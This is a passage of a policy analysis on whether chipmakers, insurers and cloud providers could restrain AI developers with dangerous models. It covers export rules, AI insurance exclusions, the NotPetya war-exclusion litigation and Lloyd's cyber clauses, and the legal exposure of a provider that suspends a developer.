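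The effect of the Chip Security Act would depend on how the department applied it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would let the department rely on inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. Officials could check the signals for themselves, but company statements would add little to what buyers already promise. None of the three involves switching a chip off.

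### What the law makes chipmakers check

These rules all depend on the buyer's country. New American export rules require a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of a higher risk of diversion, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A manager at one Nvidia reseller complained to Martin that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region", since customers who had already passed background checks now had to wait for approval.

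The rules also cover renting. An overseas data centre needs a licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, the measure used in American export rules. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. The licence requirement depends on how much computing power the customer gets and where its headquarters are, not on what it is training.

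An export licence is not a judgment about safety. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that the Commerce Department had approved Nvidia's sale of at least 879,000 advanced AI chips to firms with ties to China's armed forces (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). The department decided whether the sales could go ahead, and Nvidia shipped the chips. A chipmaker used to working this way has little practice in deciding for itself that a legal customer is too dangerous to supply.

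An American developer with a hazardous model would pass every one of these checks. Nvidia could still refuse to supply it, and a new group at the company might consider doing so. The group, led by a new vice president who reports to Huang, will assess the national security risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers. That arguably includes a credible report that a customer's model could help someone make a pathogen. But Nvidia set the group up in response to smuggling, has announced no way for outside researchers to reach it, and part-owns some of the developers the group would have to judge.

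## How insurers price, condition and exclude AI risk

An insurer agrees to pay when a customer's activities harm somebody, and it can influence an AI developer through the price and conditions of that coverage. Unlike cloud providers and chipmakers, it has no servers or chips to withhold. In 2026 many American insurers obtained permission to stop covering harm from AI. Excluding that harm protects insurers from claims but gives up most of their influence.

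### From application to claim

A company that wants liability cover first fills in a questionnaire, which the insurer's underwriters use to decide whether to offer a policy. In most US states, the insurer can later void the policy if the applicant misstated something important. An insurer could therefore learn of a third-party finding even if no law required the developer to report it. If the insurer asked about known jailbreaks, a developer that concealed a researcher's report would risk losing its cover.

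The insurer then sets a price, roughly:

premium = chance of a loss × amount the insurer would pay + expenses + cost of capital

The cost of capital is what the insurer gives up by keeping money in reserve for a bad year. In principle, a developer that halves its chance of an accident pays much less, but only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. Otherwise it charges according to the customer's size and industry. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude prices restrain companies a little, because the premium rises as they do more of the risky activity. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, though he did his research before joining.

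Insurers can also make safeguards a condition of cover. Cyber insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. They used to rely on annual questionnaires, but Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously, partly through partnerships with large cloud providers that already hold much of the information. If a customer breaks a condition, the insurer may refuse to pay a claim or renew the policy.

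An AI insurer could require a developer to keep certain safeguards running, and could test them itself. It could not switch the model off, and it would have no duty to tell anyone else what it found.

### Whether insurance reduces harm

Insurers have helped to make other dangerous activities safer. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still turn its model codes into law, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers also inspect American nuclear plants. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, whereas the latest government report at the time had estimated once in every 20,000.

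Trout's most encouraging example is workers' compensation. American law made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also improved in those years, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the insurers caused.

The standard objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay for the consequences. Trout accepts this, but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where companies were already taking too little care. He thinks this is true of frontier developers, because they are racing each other for a huge market and because safety research by one of them also benefits its competitors. Two sceptics he cites, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a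 way that rewards safety.

Trout also concedes that an insurer can sometimes save more money with lawyers than with safeguards. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. An AI developer that took similar advice might commission fewer tests of dangerous capabilities or keep fewer records of the results. Any outside body assessing the model would then have less evidence.

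Workers' compensation avoided much of this problem because the law had settled who paid, so an insurer could save money only by preventing injuries. American courts have not yet settled when a developer must pay for harm that a stranger does with its model.

### Why insurers find AI difficult

Insurers can cover large numbers of losses if the losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1-in-100 chance of losing $10 million in any year. It expects about ten claims a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely have to pay more than $200 million. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the 1-in-100 chance is of a fault in the model that hits them all at once. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much money available.

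Real losses would fall somewhere between these extremes. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same point about model developers in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, saying that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that turned into a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

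Underwriters also lack information. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment that tested generative AI against the insurance industry's usual nine criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the gap between what the customer and the insurer know. CSIS considers the last the most fundamental, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards customers describe exist.

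Trout thinks the lack of past losses matters less than people suppose, because every new risk starts without a record and researchers can test a live AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant.

Testing is harder when a developer withholds the model from the public. After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asked what happens when insurers' usual evaluators cannot access the most capable models. It also found the usual published benchmark scores unhelpful, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Most measure accuracy on a fixed set of questions, which gives an underwriter little idea of how often a model will cause losses or how large they will be.

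### What an exclusion does

An exclusion is a clause that removes a class of losses from a policy. Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a patient sues. Under an ordinary liability policy, the insurer hires the lawyers and pays any damages up to the policy's limit. With an AI exclusion, the hospital has to hire the lawyers and pay the damages itself. The patient can still sue, though she may collect less if the hospital is short of money. The chatbot keeps answering questions unless the hospital removes it.

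The hospital may well do that, or at least supervise the chatbot more closely, since it would now pay for every mistake. An exclusion can therefore make a company with plenty of assets more careful. It has less effect on a company that would go bankrupt anyway, and it treats careful and careless companies alike. The insurer also has less reason to ask about the chatbot or inspect it.

An insurer's exclusion or refusal can stop an activity when someone else requires the cover. CSIS describes how the United States and its allies used such a requirement against Iran in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry insurance for spills and collisions. Sanctions cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, the ships could no longer unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers that had lost $32.5 billion limited or dropped terrorism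 cover, and Trout writes that major construction projects stopped because bank loans often required that cover.

Something similar could happen to the data centres that AI depends on. Their lenders and investors have their own insurance requirements, according to S&P Global. Its credit analysts expect single sites to be worth $20–30 billion, more than insurers can fully cover. But data-centre policies mainly insure the building and its equipment against events such as fire, so an underwriter has little reason to ask whether a model trained inside could help someone make a pathogen.

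CSIS argues that most businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they cannot insure, and calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the United States. That may be true of a small software supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance before signing, but it does not describe frontier developers well, because they sell to businesses worldwide with far less cover than their possible liabilities. A customer typically asks for enough insurance to pay for its own losses and has little reason to ask about harm to third parties.

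### The standard exclusions

Most American general liability policies, which cover injury and damage that a business causes to others, use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). Its parent company, Verisk, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, describes each exclusion.

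| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes, if it arises out of generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability, both main parts | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

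Personal and advertising injury covers claims such as libel and copyright infringement in an advertisement. An insurer that used CG 40 48 would refuse to defend a company whose chatbot defamed someone, but would still pay if the chatbot's advice put someone in hospital. CG 40 47 excludes both kinds of claim. All three forms define generative AI as a learning system or model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses".

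The phrase "arising out of" could cause the most argument. If an engineer uses an AI assistant to draft part of a bridge design and the bridge later fails, the insurer may claim that the damage arose out of generative AI. In *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, Jones Day, a law firm that represents policyholders, recommends negotiating the phrase out of the contract or adding exceptions for incidental use. It also points out that courts are supposed to read exclusions narrowly, so an insurer relying on a remote connection to AI might lose.

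W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further in 2025 with an exclusion it called "absolute", written for policies that protect directors and officers, professionals accused of mistakes, and managers of benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the full wording. The clause excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. It also excludes claims over promises made by a customer-service chatbot, the insured company's public statements about AI, and its failure to detect AI-generated content from someone else.

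Berkley's definition of AI is much wider than ISO's. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include a spam filter or a bank's fraud detector. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect disputes because the brokers, claims staff and judges who apply the clause will rarely know how a given system works. These lawyers act for policyholders, which gives them a reason to criticise the clause, but the definition does look hard to apply.

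Part of Berkley's clause excludes claims arising from "any demand, request, or order by any person or entity" that the company investigate, contain or respond to the risks of AI. If a developer ignored an outside researcher's warning about a dangerous model and shareholders later sued its directors for doing nothing, Berkley could refuse to pay. The directors would have more reason to take the warning seriously, because they could not count on the insurer to defend them. But Berkley would have little reason to ask how the developer handles such warnings, since it would not have to pay for the consequences.

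### How many insurers use them

By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. CSIS also found that more than 60 property and casualty insurers had filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

Neither figure measures how many businesses have lost cover. The requests came from subsidiaries of large insurers, so one group may account for several of them. Approval also only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and the insurer may apply it only to its riskiest customers. But the filings probably miss some exclusions already in force, because specialist insurers in the US surplus lines market usually don't need a state's approval for their wording. Big "I" reports that some of these insurers were using AI exclusions before the ISO forms came out.

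The trade press suggests that insurers adopted the exclusions gradually. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quoted Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer who had seen a growing number of filings. She said that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do, and how widely insurers use the forms may not become clear until customers renew their policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

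Insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions more slowly than George Lewin-Smith predicted. He co-founded Testudo, a specialist insurer that sells replacement cover, and had told Big "I" that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately.

Insurance policies that do not mention AI generally cover AI losses by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers therefore pay for a risk they never priced, much as they did for hacking losses under older policies until they excluded those too.

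### What insurers offer instead

An insurer that doesn't want to exclude AI completely can add a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss within a larger policy. A company with $10 million of liability cover might have only $1 million of it for AI-related losses. The insurer still has money at stake in the customer's safeguards, but only up to that $1 million.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool, and Beazley's underwriters ask set questions about how a customer manages AI before they offer cover. CFC wrote AI cover explicitly into seven of its product lines in June 2026. CSIS, which describes all three, reports that specialist cover is limited to $25–50 million per customer.

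Munich Re's approach comes closest to insurance that restrains conduct, because a tool that fails its evaluation gets no cover. Testudo, by contrast, told Big "I" before its launch that its policies would not involve long, invasive audits. It also said it would not yet insure developers of generative models or companies that modify those models for sale. It expected developers to rely on ordinary technology liability policies, one of the types of policy from which insurers are now beginning to exclude AI. So most of this new cover is for businesses that use AI. Even the largest specialist policy would be small for a frontier developer.

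### What OpenAI and Anthropic could buy

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements*, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that the cover was far too small for the lawsuits OpenAI faced. Even $300 million was only 0.5% of the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors, a total reported by Semafor.

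Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it for copyright infringement, and it paid at least part of that from its own funds because its insurance did not cover the full amount. Copyright is a fairly ordinary legal risk, and nobody was physically hurt. If insurers would not cover all of that settlement, they are unlikely to cover a disaster hundreds of times larger.

Anthropic has since told investors much the same in its October prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It warned that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm AI incidents could cause (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also said a single insurer,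 or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

The filing also disclosed indemnities with no upper limit and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses, and without a limit Anthropic could owe more than any policy would reimburse.

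Companies selling shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of, since a shareholder who was warned has a weaker case if they sue. About 90 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). But the insurance warning matches what Aon and the press had already reported. Anthropic also states in the filing that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic still sold its shares the following month, so investors did not require full insurance before investing.

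The largest companies depend on insurers even less. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive may help its parent manage money, but it cannot refuse to cover its parent because a model is dangerous.

### A worked example of an uninsured catastrophe

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. For scale, Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion.

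If an AI project has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million a year. A $300 million insurance policy would cover 0.03% of the damage. Even if the developer spent everything it had and the insurer paid in full, victims and taxpayers would bear about 95% of the loss.

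Now suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of the catastrophe in half, at a cost of $200 million a year.

| | Expected loss each year | Saving from the safeguard each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone affected | $1 billion | $500 million |
| The developer, counting only its assets | At most $50 million | At most $25 million |
| The insurer, with a $300 million policy | $300,000 | $150,000 |

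The safeguard is worth far more than it costs, but neither the developer nor the insurer gains enough to pay for it. The insurer could justify a premium discount of about $150,000, which would make no difference to a developer of this size. An insurer liable for the whole $1 trillion would have a strong reason to insist on the safeguard, but no private insurer could pay such a claim. Some proposals therefore combine compulsory cover with government support.

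The example leaves out an important incentive, which is that a developer's shareholders can lose the market value of the company, and this may be many times its assets. If that value were $500 billion and the catastrophe would wipe it out, the safeguard would save shareholders an expected $250 million a year, more than it costs. Fear of losing that value would then restrain the developer far more than its insurance policy would. This assumes that the directors believe the 1-in-1,000 figure, and that the safeguard does not delay a release while a competitor goes ahead.

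## How insurers excluded state-backed cyberattacks

In 2017 a single cyberattack led to more than $1 billion in claims that some insurers refused to pay, citing exclusions written for ordinary wars. They had little success in court and replaced those exclusions with new ones for state-backed hacking.

### The NotPetya claims

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to at least 64 countries. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a program firms in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government, and hidden their code in the program's updates. NotPetya scrambled a computer's files and displayed a ransom demand, but most victims could not recover their files.

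The American drugmaker Merck had a server in Ukraine that fetched the updates automatically. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck claimed $1.4 billion. Mondelez, which makes Oreo cookies, lost the use of 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and claimed more than $100 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

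Both companies claimed under property insurance. Merck's 26 policies covered "all risks", up to $1.75 billion after Merck had paid the first $150 million itself, and expressly covered corrupted data and software. Its insurers cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. They had hired the investigation firm Kroll, which concluded with high confidence that the attackers were very likely working for Russia. The exclusion in Mondelez's policy, which Masters (2022) reproduces, was almost identical. Neither exclusion mentioned cyberattacks.

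### What the courts decided

Merck sued in August 2018. In December 2021 a New Jersey trial judge held that the exclusion did not apply. He reasoned that insurers had known for years that governments carried out cyberattacks but had not changed the wording, so Merck could reasonably assume that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare.

Eight insurers appealed, with $699 million at stake, after most of the others had settled. The eight argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. In May 2023 the appeal judges disagreed and held that the exclusion required military action. American courts had applied such exclusions to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after an aircraft dropped a flare, but never outside a war or concerted military action. The judges read the clause narrowly and held that it would not apply even if a government had launched NotPetya,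 so they did not decide whether Russia was responsible.

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the scheduled argument (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim*, 2024). Mondelez and its insurer, Zurich American, had settled on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was expected to close (Wood, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*, 2022). The terms of both settlements are confidential, so the share of the claims the insurers paid is not public.

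The appeal ruling binds only New Jersey's lower courts, and courts elsewhere may not follow it. The law firm Simmons & Simmons suggests in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) that an English court might well reach a different conclusion.

### The Lloyd's requirement

Insurers started rewriting their policies before they lost in court. Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance under common rules. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that run the syndicates, published four model clauses in November 2021, about two weeks before the first Merck ruling. Few insurers adopted them at first, and the industry was still arguing over the wording in May 2022, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* (2022).

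In August 2022, Lloyd's issued market bulletin Y5381, which required that, from 31 March 2023, every standalone cyber policy sold in its market exclude the worst state-backed attacks. Lloyd's was worried about correlated losses. It explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) that a state may attack to disrupt another state's functioning, so its attacks may be designed to cause failures across a whole economy.

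According to Simmons & Simmons, a compliant policy must at least:

- exclude losses from war, unless another clause already does;
- exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security;
- make clear whether this also excludes losses on computers outside the impaired state;
- set out a robust way for the parties to agree on whether a state was responsible.

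The rule therefore does not require insurers to exclude all state-backed hacking, although some of the four model clauses go further than the minimum.

| Model clause | State attack as part of a war | State attack that cripples a country | Other state attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No. 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| No. 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered up to an amount stated in the policy |
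| No. 3 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| No. 4 | Excluded | Excluded, except on computers outside that country | Covered |

The fourth has been the most popular. The market association revised all four in January 2023, and a rival version from Munich Re and the broker Marsh is available.

Merck might have recovered most of its money even under the fourth clause. If its insurers had proved that Russia launched NotPetya and that the attack crippled Ukraine, the clause would have excluded Merck's losses on computers in Ukraine but covered those everywhere else. The insurers would have done better to argue that NotPetya was part of the war in eastern Ukraine, which began in 2014, because the exception for computers elsewhere does not apply to attacks that are part of a war. Some insurers had extended the exception to wartime attacks, but since January 2025 Lloyd's has allowed this only as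 separate, explicit cover.

### Proving that a state was responsible

It can be hard to tell whether a state was behind a cyberattack, because a hacker can route it through several countries, imitate another group's methods or work for a government only some of the time. The model clauses therefore have to settle whose opinion on this counts, and the two versions of the fourth clause do so differently.

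The original, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), gives most weight to attribution by the government of the country where the affected computers are. Suppose an attack wrecks a company's computers in Germany, and the United States blames Russia while Germany is still investigating. The insurer may treat Russia as responsible if that is a reasonable inference, and it pays nothing until Germany decides. If Germany takes unreasonably long, stays silent or says it cannot tell who was responsible, the insurer has to prove that Russia was responsible using other available evidence.

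This is hard on the customer, which may need the money within days to rebuild its systems. It also works badly for multinationals. If one attack damaged a company's computers in Germany and Russia, the two governments would probably disagree about who launched it, and the clause does not explain how to treat a loss that spans both countries.

The revised version, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), drops the order of precedence and the pause in payment. The customer and the insurer consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include a government's official statement. The insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies. In the German example, the insurer could rely on the American statement, and the customer could argue that Germany's silence counted against it. If they could not agree, a court or arbitrator would decide. Some policies use a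 variant that omits the paragraph on attribution, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*.

To apply the exclusion, the insurer must show that a state was responsible for the attack and, unless the attack was part of a war, that it had a "major detrimental impact" on a country's essential services, security or defence. The clause does not define how severe or how long the disruption must be. Simmons & Simmons asks whether the exclusion would still apply if a country restored its security quickly.

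Two attacks in 2026 show how high this bar probably is. On 11 March a pro-Iranian group called Handala attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, and claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems. The ratings firm Moody's thought that an attack on one corporation, "however severe", probably fell below the threshold (*Iran-linked cyberattack sparks policy debate*). It was less sure about a coordinated campaign of smaller attacks, which together might cross it. That summer, attackers disrupted the control systems of water utilities in at least seven American states. Investigators suspected Iran, but early in August nobody had definitively established who was responsible, according to Snape (2026) in *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate*. Several utilities switched to manual operation and officials reported no harm to drinking water, so an insurer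 would struggle to show that the attacks had crippled the country.

### The clauses in court

No court appears to have ruled on the new clauses. Stryker would have been an obvious test case, but it seems to have had no cyber insurance (Haynes Boone, *Repko in Healthcare Info Security*, 2026).

The nearest ruling came from the English High Court in July 2026 and concerned the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which saboteurs blew up in September 2022. The operator claimed €580 million under a property policy that excluded damage "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequence of war". The judge, Dame Clare Moulder, considered Russia, the United States, and Ukraine or a Ukrainian group as possible culprits. She did not have to choose between them, because she found that the war in Ukraine would have been a significant cause of the sabotage whichever of them had done it.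 For the exclusion to apply, the war had to be a noticeable contributing cause, though not necessarily the main one (HFW, *Court dismisses Nord Stream pipeline insurance claim*).

The law firm HFW thought the result was unsurprising in many respects, while the Norwegian firm Wikborg Rein (2026) called the approach novel because it avoided identifying the perpetrator.

The ruling matters for cyber insurance because the 2021 model clause opens with the same words, and the 2023 version still excludes losses "directly or indirectly arising from a war". An insurer could argue that an attack on a European bank was a consequence of the war in Ukraine, whoever launched it. If a court agreed, the insurer would not need the rules on attribution. A judge might reject the argument, since the drafters wrote separate rules for cyberattacks and presumably meant them to be used. But the policyholder would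 have to persuade an English court that has just read very similar words broadly.

### Effects on cover, prices and security

Most state-backed hacking probably remains insured. In August 2026 American prosecutors charged 17 members of an Iranian hacking group over intrusions into 144 universities and at least 42 companies, many of them carried out for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that attacks like these generally fall short of the threshold for exclusion in the fourth model clause.

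Cover has become more complicated, though. A large company usually buys a tower, a stack of policies from different insurers in which each pays once the one below runs out. Marsh has found towers with five or more different war exclusions (Araullo, *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*, 2026), so one insurer might pay for an attack while the next refuses. Outside Lloyd's, many policies still use wording from before the Second World War. Some Lloyd's syndicates complained that the rules made them less competitive against insurers outside the market, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024).

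Some insurers are again selling cover for state-backed attacks, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* (2026). The same month, the magazine reported that people in the industry worried most about underpricing in a soft market, where insurers cut prices to compete for business. Cyber premiums rose steeply in 2021 and 2022, mainly because of ransomware, and then fell. Any separate effect of the exclusions on premiums is hard to see.

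There is also little sign that the exclusions changed the security measures insurers ask for. Ransomware had already led insurers to demand more, and they now offer help too. From September 2026, companies that buy cyber cover through Marsh in Asia, outside China, can have the security firm Resilience scan their internet-facing systems at no extra cost. Resilience's clients have fixed 77% of the weaknesses it judged serious enough to report, according to *Marsh And Resilience Bundle Threat Hunting Into Asia Cyber Insurance* (Hinton, 2026). An insurer benefits from that service only because it still pays for most break-ins. If Lloyd's had required everyone to use the first model clause, insurers would have had less reason to help customers keep out foreign governments' hackers.

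### What carries over to AI

Insurers worry that both cyberattacks and AI failures could cause losses at many companies at once. NotPetya spread to companies around the world through one compromised software update, and a fault in a shared AI model could affect as many. Swiss Re argued in September 2026 that private insurers cannot bear the losses from a cyber event that causes very large numbers of claims (Hinton, *Swiss Re*, 2026).

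Both kinds of risk also reached insurers through policies that were not written for them. In September 2026 the analytics firm CyberCube published a grid that sets six kinds of AI loss against eleven types of policy. It left every square blank for insurers to mark as covered, unclear or excluded, according to Hinton in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (2026). The Merck rulings give insurers a good reason to settle each square with explicit policy wording, because an American court may refuse to apply an old exclusion to a new technology.

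Insurers are moving faster on AI. Almost six years passed between NotPetya and the Lloyd's deadline. The standard American exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, a little over three years after the release of ChatGPT and before any AI accident had caused losses on NotPetya's scale.

The broadest standard AI exclusion applies however small the loss, so it resembles the first model cyber clause more than the popular fourth. An AI clause modelled on the fourth would exclude only failures that harmed a very large number of customers at once. Insurers would still pay for ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, so they would keep a reason to check their customers' safeguards. But they would have no stake in preventing the largest disasters. They would also have to define the threshold more clearly than the cyber clauses do.

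#### Influence over the cause

A more important difference is who causes the loss. Insurers cannot inspect Russia's military hackers or charge them higher premiums, so excluding their attacks did not reduce insurers' influence over the attackers. Insurers did lose some influence over how well the victims defended themselves.

An AI developer may be the insurer's customer or that customer's supplier, so an insurer that excludes AI gives up some influence over the company best placed to prevent the harm. Insurers' exclusion of state-backed cyberattacks is therefore weak evidence that AI exclusions don't harm safety.

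#### Proving causation

It is usually hard to establish who carried out a cyberattack, whereas after an AI accident people will often know which model was involved but find it hard to establish how much it contributed. Suppose an amateur uses a chatbot to help write malware that shuts down a hospital. He might have managed with a search engine instead. If the developer kept records of the conversation, they may show the model's output, but not what he would have done without it. If he ran a published model on his own computer, there may be no records at all.

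Government intelligence agencies investigate foreign hackers and sometimes publish their conclusions, but no public body routinely determines whether an AI model caused a particular loss. A third-party finding that a model can write such malware would help, but it would not show that the model wrote it in a particular case, just as Russia's ability to launch an attack doesn't prove that it launched one.

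The insurer's burden may be lighter than this suggests. AI exclusions typically apply to losses "arising out of" AI. If a court read those words as broadly as the English judge read the Nord Stream exclusion, the insurer would only have to show that the model contributed noticeably to the loss. A New Jersey court might require a good deal more, so much could depend on which law governs the policy.

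A foreign government's hackers could also use a commercial AI model, and a single attack might then give a company's insurers different grounds for refusing to pay. The cyber insurer would investigate whether a state was behind the attack and whether the attack had crippled a country. The liability insurer, facing lawsuits from injured third parties, would investigate whether the loss arose out of AI.

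## Why firms without a duty hold back, and whether they should

Suppose an outside researcher shows a cloud provider that a customer's model can help a novice make a pathogen. The customer is a rich frontier developer that pays its bills and has broken no law. If the provider suspends the developer, the developer may sue within days, whereas the provider will probably never have to defend doing nothing in court. The provider may also own part of the developer. People have already argued over whether companies should cut off customers in spite of such pressures, in disputes about websites, card payments and bank accounts.

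### Suspending a paying developer

The developer would probably start with a claim for breach of contract, as Parler did in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021). Parler argued that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach. But the next clause of the contract let Amazon end the agreement at once if it had the right to suspend, and any breach gave it that right. Parler did not deny the breach, so it was unlikely to win.

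A frontier developer would deny breaching its contract, arguing that no term forbids a model from having a dangerous capability. Its negotiated contract may also lack the broad clauses that protected Amazon. If a court agreed with the developer, the provider would owe damages. Amazon's standard terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. That is a small sum for a start-up, but Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years, an average of at least $11 billion a year. Some courts also refuse to enforce such limits when the breach was deliberate wrongdoing.

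A court could also order the provider to restore service while the case continued. Judges ask whether the customer will probably win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and what fairness and the public interest require. The threat of going out of business can count as irreparable harm, but Parler weakened its case by admitting that damages would cover much of its loss. For an AI developer, the public interest would depend largely on whether the researcher was right. The court ruled ten days after Parler sued, so a judge might have to assess a model's dangers about as quickly.

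The developer could also sue over the customers it lost. Under Washington state law, which governed Parler's suit against Amazon, a company that exercises its legal rights in good faith does not wrongfully interfere with someone else's business. The plaintiff has to show an improper purpose or improper means, and Parler offered only speculation. A developer suing Amazon or Google could cite the competing models both companies sell as a sign of improper purpose, and its lawyers could demand their internal emails.

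A provider that suspends a developer risks a defamation claim mainly if it explains why, and customers and reporters will ask. In an American court, the developer would have to prove that the provider made a false statement of fact that damaged the developer's reputation. A well-known developer would probably count as a public figure, and would then also have to prove, under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, that the provider knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The provider would have a strong defence if it reran the researcher's test and described the result accurately. Passing on the accusation while its own engineers doubted it would leave it open to liability, because repeating a false accusation counts as making one. English law is harder on the provider, which has to prove that its statement was true or establish another defence, such as public interest.

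A provider would probably win all three cases if its contract had a broad suspension clause, it had tested its finding, and it had worded its public statements carefully. But it would still have a large customer as an opponent for years.

### When several suppliers refuse together

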